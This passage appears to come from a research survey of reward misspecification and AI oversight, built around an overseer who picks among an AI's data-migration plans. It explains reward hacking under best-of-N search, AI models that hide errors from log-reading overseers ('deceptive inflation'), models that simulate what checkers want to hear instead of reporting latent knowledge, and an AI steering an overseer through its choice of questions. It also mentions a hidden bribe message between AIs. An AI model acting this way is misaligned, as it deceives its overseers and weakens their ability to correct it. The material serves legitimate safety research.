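Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1, the other two start at 7, and nothing can fall below zero:

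| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while true utility rises and then falls below where it started. Good early results are therefore no evidence that further optimisation will help. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own version, the same thing happened whichever two attributes the proxy included.

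### Updating the reward along the way

One remedy is to keep the omitted attributes at their current levels, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But the AI would have to avoid changing things that nobody has listed, which is the problem that general penalties for side effects are meant to solve.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose that the person check the world at regular intervals and each time keep the reward, replace it or switch the AI off. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the AI could ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a listed one before the first check. The only safe choice is then to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume that the AI is *efficient*, meaning that it sacrifices an omitted attribute only when the listed ones benefit. Under this assumption, if the proxy includes the attributes with the highest sensitivities, a small gain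 in the proxy also makes the person better off.

In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement are the right attributes to include at the start because they have the highest sensitivities, 0.5 compared with 0.07 for the other two. Midway, all four sensitivities are 0.1, so the designers should stop or change the proxy. The two remedies work even better together in the model, where the process converges to the best possible state if the omitted attributes stay fixed and each new proxy pairs the most sensitive attribute with the least sensitive one.

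The AI must change the world slowly relative to how often the person checks, and must not interfere with the person's ability to change the reward. The model also assumes that the person can see the whole state and knows how much each attribute matters. The person in the model leaves attributes out because a complete list is impractical, whereas the company's overseer has forgotten reversibility and wouldn't know to add it. If plan B takes a single weekend, the overseer may not get a second check anyway.

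*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) presents a method that corrects a flawed reward by collecting comparisons between the behaviour that reward produces and a reference policy. The average regret per round shrinks towards zero under certain conditions, including that the true value is a weighted sum of features the program already has, so this guarantee would not cover reversibility either.

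### Low error and high regret

An AI can also learn a reward function from examples without anyone listing features. It is natural to expect that if the learned rewards are accurate on average, the plan they recommend will be nearly the best. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show why this can fail. They measure a reward model's error on the responses that a language model usually writes:

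error = average of (learned reward − true reward)²

The best response may be one that the language model rarely writes, so it hardly affects this average. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any method of choosing a response, there are cases where the regret is at least

¼ × √(C × error)

Here C measures how rarely the language model writes the responses that a better policy would choose. If the model writes the best response once in 400 attempts, C is 400. An error of 0.01, which corresponds to a typical mistake of a tenth of a point, then allows a regret of at least half a point.

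A learned reward can even match people's answers perfectly and still lead to the worst possible policy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) construct such a case in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. An agent starts in a waiting state that is hard to leave. When it gets out, it reaches a stepping stone, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can move to a goal worth many points, which sends it back to the waiting state. If the goal is worth 20 points and each attempt to leave the waiting state has a 1 in 50 chance of success, the best policy repeats this cycle and earns about 0.37 points per step.

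A person comparing single steps will prefer reaching the stepping stone to waiting, because the goal comes next. The usual learning method assumes that people judge only the rewards of the steps they see. With unlimited data, it assigns the stepping stone a reward 18.3 points higher than the waiting state's, and the goal a reward 19.6 points higher. These rewards reproduce the person's choices exactly. But the agent can stay on the stepping stone indefinitely, so the best policy under the learned rewards is to stay there forever, which actually loses 1 point per step.

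Longer clips reduce this confusion between a state's reward and its long-term value, but Marklund and colleagues prove that even slight confusion has the same effect if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach. Their proof covers only this three-state example, though they expect similar problems in more realistic environments.

Some scoring errors are harmless or even useful. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), scoring a mediocre response too low can speed up training, because the model stops writing it and writes better ones instead. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model's accuracy alone doesn't determine how quickly training improves the true reward. For the company, an error matters only if it affects a plan that could be chosen.

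### Four plans or five thousand

The number of plans the AI searches makes a large difference. Suppose its reward model scores 999 of every 1,000 plans correctly and overrates the other one by 10 points, enough to put it first on any list. The average squared error is only 0.1, but a long search will probably find an overrated plan:

| Plans the AI scores | Chance that an overrated plan wins |
|---|---|
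| 4 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

Even errors that average zero make the highest-scoring plan look better than it is. If all plans are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest of four scores is about 1 point too high on average, and the highest of 1,000 is about 3.2 points too high. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler with introducing this *optimizer's curse* in 2006 and distinguishes it from regret. In this example, the company would be disappointed by its plan but would have no reason to regret choosing it, because no other plan would have been better.

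With *best-of-N*, the usual method for language models, a model generates N responses and the one with the highest learned reward is chosen. When Huang and colleagues tried it on school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose and then fell as N grew, while the learned reward stayed high. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests with 800 prompts and 12,600 responses to each. The true reward could fall with more sampling even when the reward model was trained on correct labels, and the effect was stronger when 25 percent of the labels were noisy.

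Checking how often the best-of-N response beats an ordinary one won't reveal the problem if the same reward model judges both. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that the best-of-N response wins with probability N/(N + 1), or 99 percent when N is 99, while its regret can grow roughly with the square root of N.

Huang and colleagues propose a more cautious method that limits how far the choice can depart from what the language model usually writes. They prove that once there are enough candidates, adding more doesn't make the results worse. However, the limit means the method may reject an unusual plan even if it is the best one.

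Training is also a search, and it may have similar effects. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a comparison of two related DeepSeek models on a test that rewarded exploiting loopholes. The exploit rate was 0.6 percent for the original model and 13.9 percent for the version with extra reinforcement learning. The survey treats this as suggestive because the comparison covers only one family of models.

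An overseer choosing among four plans is much safer than one who receives the winner of a huge search, as long as the AI didn't use the same scores to pick the four. An error in the scores then matters only if it affects one of those plans, and the overseer can read them all. But if the AI scored 5,000 drafts and showed the overseer the top four, all four are winners of a large search.

### What the AI knows and the overseer doesn't

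A reminder might be enough for the overseer to consider reversibility. The problem is harder if the AI predicts a consequence that the overseer doesn't suspect. Suppose the overseer believes last night's backup could restore the old system, but the AI predicts that plan B will replace the encryption keys and make the backup unreadable. The overseer has no reason to ask about the keys.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described the general problem as *eliciting latent knowledge*. The aim is to train an AI to report honestly what it believes, including about things its trainers can't observe. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define an honest answer as the one the AI considers most probable. An *evaluation simulator* instead gives whatever answer the person checking it would consider correct.

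Trainers can reward answers only when they can check them, and the honest AI and the simulator may give the same answers in those cases. If the trainers ask whether ordinary backups can be restored, both answer correctly. If the overseer then asks about plan B, the honest AI says the backup will be unreadable, while the simulator says it will work, because that is what the overseer would conclude.

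Friedl and colleagues prove that this can happen even if the checker never makes a mistake during training. The proof assumes only that the checker would make a mistake in some other situation and that the training method does not favor one equally capable AI over another. If the checker makes predictable mistakes during training, every AI that always earns the highest possible reward is a simulator.

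The theorem about perfect checking proves only that training *may* produce a simulator. A method might avoid the problem by examining the AI's internal workings or by favouring honest AIs for some other reason. Friedl and colleagues don't propose a solution, and they assume that the AI and its trainers describe the world with the same variables, which makes the problem easier than it might be in practice.

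Some evidence suggests that language models contain information that their answers don't reliably include. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites findings that models can estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that patterns in their internal activity are related to the truth. It proposes training a model under checkers of varying quality, so that in use it can answer as if an ideal checker were judging it.

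There is much less evidence on whether models disclose such knowledge. Finke (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, trained models to withhold security flaws when they thought the overseer didn't know about them. This shows that models can learn to do this, but not how often ordinary models do. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, cite OpenAI's report that its o1 model sometimes knowingly left out important information. None of these results measures how often an AI that proposes plans will mention a serious consequence without being asked.

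Even an honest AI has to decide what to mention. The forum post *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?* describes a robot that could ask, "Shall I move six cm to the right?" The question is usually pointless, but vital if a cat is trapped between the robot and the wall. The post argues that an AI needs to know a lot about human values to recognise such cases. A commenter disagreed, saying that a well-meaning person could help an alien by first learning how it thinks and being very cautious until then.

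### Judging the work from a log

An overseer who sees only part of what the AI does can also teach it the wrong behavior. Lang and colleagues study people who compare an AI's actions using incomplete information, such as logs. A person infers from the logs what probably happened and prefers whichever log suggests the better outcome. Standard training treats this preference as a judgement of what really happened, so the AI learns to do whatever looks best to the person.

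Suppose a smooth move of the records is worth 10 points. If errors occur, the AI can report and repair them, which makes the move worth 6, or hide them, which makes it worth −5. When a short log contains no errors, the overseer thinks there is a probability p that the AI has hidden some. A clean short log therefore looks as if it is worth

10 × (1 − p) − 5 × p = 10 − 15p

After a smooth move, the AI can also provide a very long log that proves nothing went wrong. The overseer dislikes reading it, so this reduces the value of the move to 8. The AI learns different habits depending on how suspicious the overseer is:

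| Overseer's suspicion, p | After errors | After a smooth move |
|---|---|---|
| Below 13% | Hides them | Provides a short log |
| 13% to 27% | Hides them | Provides a long log |
| Above 27% | Reports and repairs them | Provides a long log |

Lang and colleagues call hiding errors to look better *deceptive inflation*, and sacrificing real performance to avoid looking worse *overjustification*. In this example, no level of suspicion from the overseer prevents both. They prove that if the same events always produce the same log, at least one of these problems must occur whenever the policies that look best aren't actually the best.

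They also tried telling the learning program exactly what the person believed when reading each log. In small simulations of software installation, this led to the best policy in three of four cases where standard training had failed, although they attribute one of the three to luck. In the fourth case, the person's choices didn't contain enough information.

The company could have the same problem. If p is 0.2, a clean short log appears to be worth 7 points. This fits the true values of 10 for a smooth move and −5 for hidden errors, but it also fits values of 5 and 15, because 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7. If the second pair is right, the AI should hide errors. If the overseer judges only short logs, more judgements will not show which pair is right.

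Lang and colleagues suggest combining easy judgements from logs with some full inspections, which take more work. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) notes that the ambiguity would disappear if people could accurately read what the AI knows, but that would first require a way to elicit its latent knowledge.

### An AI that chooses both the plans and the questions

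The overseer has less protection if the same AI writes the plans, chooses the questions and benefits from the answers. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while trying to maximise it. In its example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Rewards are easier to earn by becoming a banker. If the child already knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask.

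Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can change the reward function it learns on average. A stronger safeguard is to make the process *uninfluenceable*, so that the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can't affect.

Preventing rigging isn't enough. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether an agent plays white or black in a chess game, and the agent can arrange beforehand to be rewarded if its opponent wins. Each colour still has a 50 percent chance of being the one whose win is rewarded, so the process isn't riggable. But losing at chess is much easier than winning, so the agent will make the switch and lose on purpose.

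They tested the parent example on a small grid, where reaching some money gave a banker 10 points, reaching a stethoscope gave a doctor 1 point, and each step cost 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as the correct one:

| What the parents would answer | What the agent learned to do | Reward the agent expected | Correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asked the mother, although it knew the answer | 9.5 | 9.5 |
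| Both "doctor" | Avoided asking and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| Each equally likely to give either answer | Asked the father, who was closer | 5.2 | 2.45 |

An agent that used the mother's answer whether or not it asked her would have earned 9.9, 0.9 and 5.0. In the first case the standard agent wasted time on a pointless question, and in the second it avoided a useful one because the answer would have lowered its expected reward.

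The company's AI could do something similar by choosing how to word a question. In the earlier example, questions about surviving records implied an R of 0.8, and questions about lost records implied 1.3. The best plan then scores 11.2 + 6P after the first wording and 14.1 + 6P after the second. An AI that tries to maximise this score will ask about lost records, which adds 2.9 points without improving any plan.

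The Bayesian methods described earlier give some protection against this. The AI's updated beliefs about R must average out to its current beliefs, so it can't expect to push them in a particular direction by choosing a question. This protection disappears if the AI can predict how the wording will affect the overseer but ignores that effect when it interprets the answer.

Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the reward by what would have happened without the AI's influence, such as the goal a person would have written down if nobody had turned the AI on. Someone would need to define this hypothetical precisely in advance. They also warn that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. This conflicts with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's advice to keep updating the reward, because if an overseer can add reversibility to the reward later, the AI can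 try to influence what the overseer changes.

An AI can mislead the overseer without steering the answers. It might leave out reversibility because nobody included that in its model, or write four similar plans because it made them all from the same template. Even a rule that treats every plan equally can mislead, as when adding plan G changed the minimax-regret recommendation from B to A. EvalSafetyGap makes the related point that qualities can be neglected without a malicious AI.

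An AI may omit a consideration from its questions by accident or to steer the overseer. The overseer may see the same questions either way, but the cause affects which safeguards will work. Having someone else write the questions would fix an accidental omission, but a steering AI could respond by changing the plans or its explanations. One test is to change only what the AI gains from each outcome and see whether it chooses different questions. Different questions would suggest steering, though an AI that recognised the test might behave differently during it.

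### Ways to find what is missing

The simplest safeguard is to ask, "What else matters to you?" Suppose this has a 40 percent chance of reminding the overseer of reversibility. With R at 1.5, the question is worth 0.4 × 3.5 = 1.4 points, much more than the 0.25 points from the best initial question about R. The AI couldn't have calculated this, because none of its candidate reward functions includes reversibility.

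Once reversibility is on the list, one more question can decide between A and B: "Is a point of reversibility worth at least 0.3 points of speed?" If the answer is yes, A is at least as good as B for every R up to 2. But general questions often fail to bring considerations like reversibility to mind. It may help to ask about a specific situation, such as "It is Tuesday and the new system has failed. What do you need to be able to do?" However the question is worded, the overseer can't mention encryption keys they have never heard of, and if the AI chooses the situations, it also influences what the overseer remembers.

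The AI should also let the overseer answer "none of these". Without this option, choosing between two unacceptable plans looks like approving one of them. The answer doesn't reveal what is wrong, so the AI has to follow up, and the delay does harm if the old system is failing. More importantly, the overseer can reject only what looks bad. The forum post illustrates this with an AI that takes no action whenever its plan seems too strange. The AI might still persuade somebody with a video that looks ordinary but has a colour scheme that happens to hypnotise that viewer.

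Independent critics might notice what the overseer has missed. A commenter on the same post suggested having one AI propose a plan and another argue against it, with a different person judging each. If the two judges reached wildly different conclusions, something would be wrong. The commenter also asked whether the first AI could bribe the second through a message hidden in the plan.

Critics can also share blind spots. Suppose each critic has a 20 percent chance of missing a flaw. Two independent critics would both miss it 4 percent of the time. But if half of each critic's misses come from something none of them knows, the chance that both miss it is about 11 percent, and adding more critics can't reduce it below 10. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites research in which combining several reward models similarly reduced the exploitation of their errors but didn't eliminate it.

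The company can also start with reversible steps, such as moving a small batch of records while the old system keeps running, so that the overseer can react to real results before approving the rest. But this requires knowing which steps are reversible, which is the information missing in the example. If B replaces the encryption keys on the first night, even a small batch cannot be undone. Some harms also appear only months later or when all the records have moved.

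A second source of plans, such as the company's own engineers or a different AI, may reveal a feature that the first AI left out. Suppose the engineers propose plan J, which scores 5 for speed, 6.5 for reliability, 6 for privacy and 10 for reversibility. At R = 1.5, J is worth 19.75 + 6P, more than either A or B. The overseer may ask why J keeps the old system running, and discover what the other plans lacked.

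However, the first AI would discard J because B is at least as good on every feature that AI knows about. The overseer therefore needs to see the engineers' plans before the AI filters them, which means more reading. If the second source is another copy of the same AI, it will probably leave out the same things.
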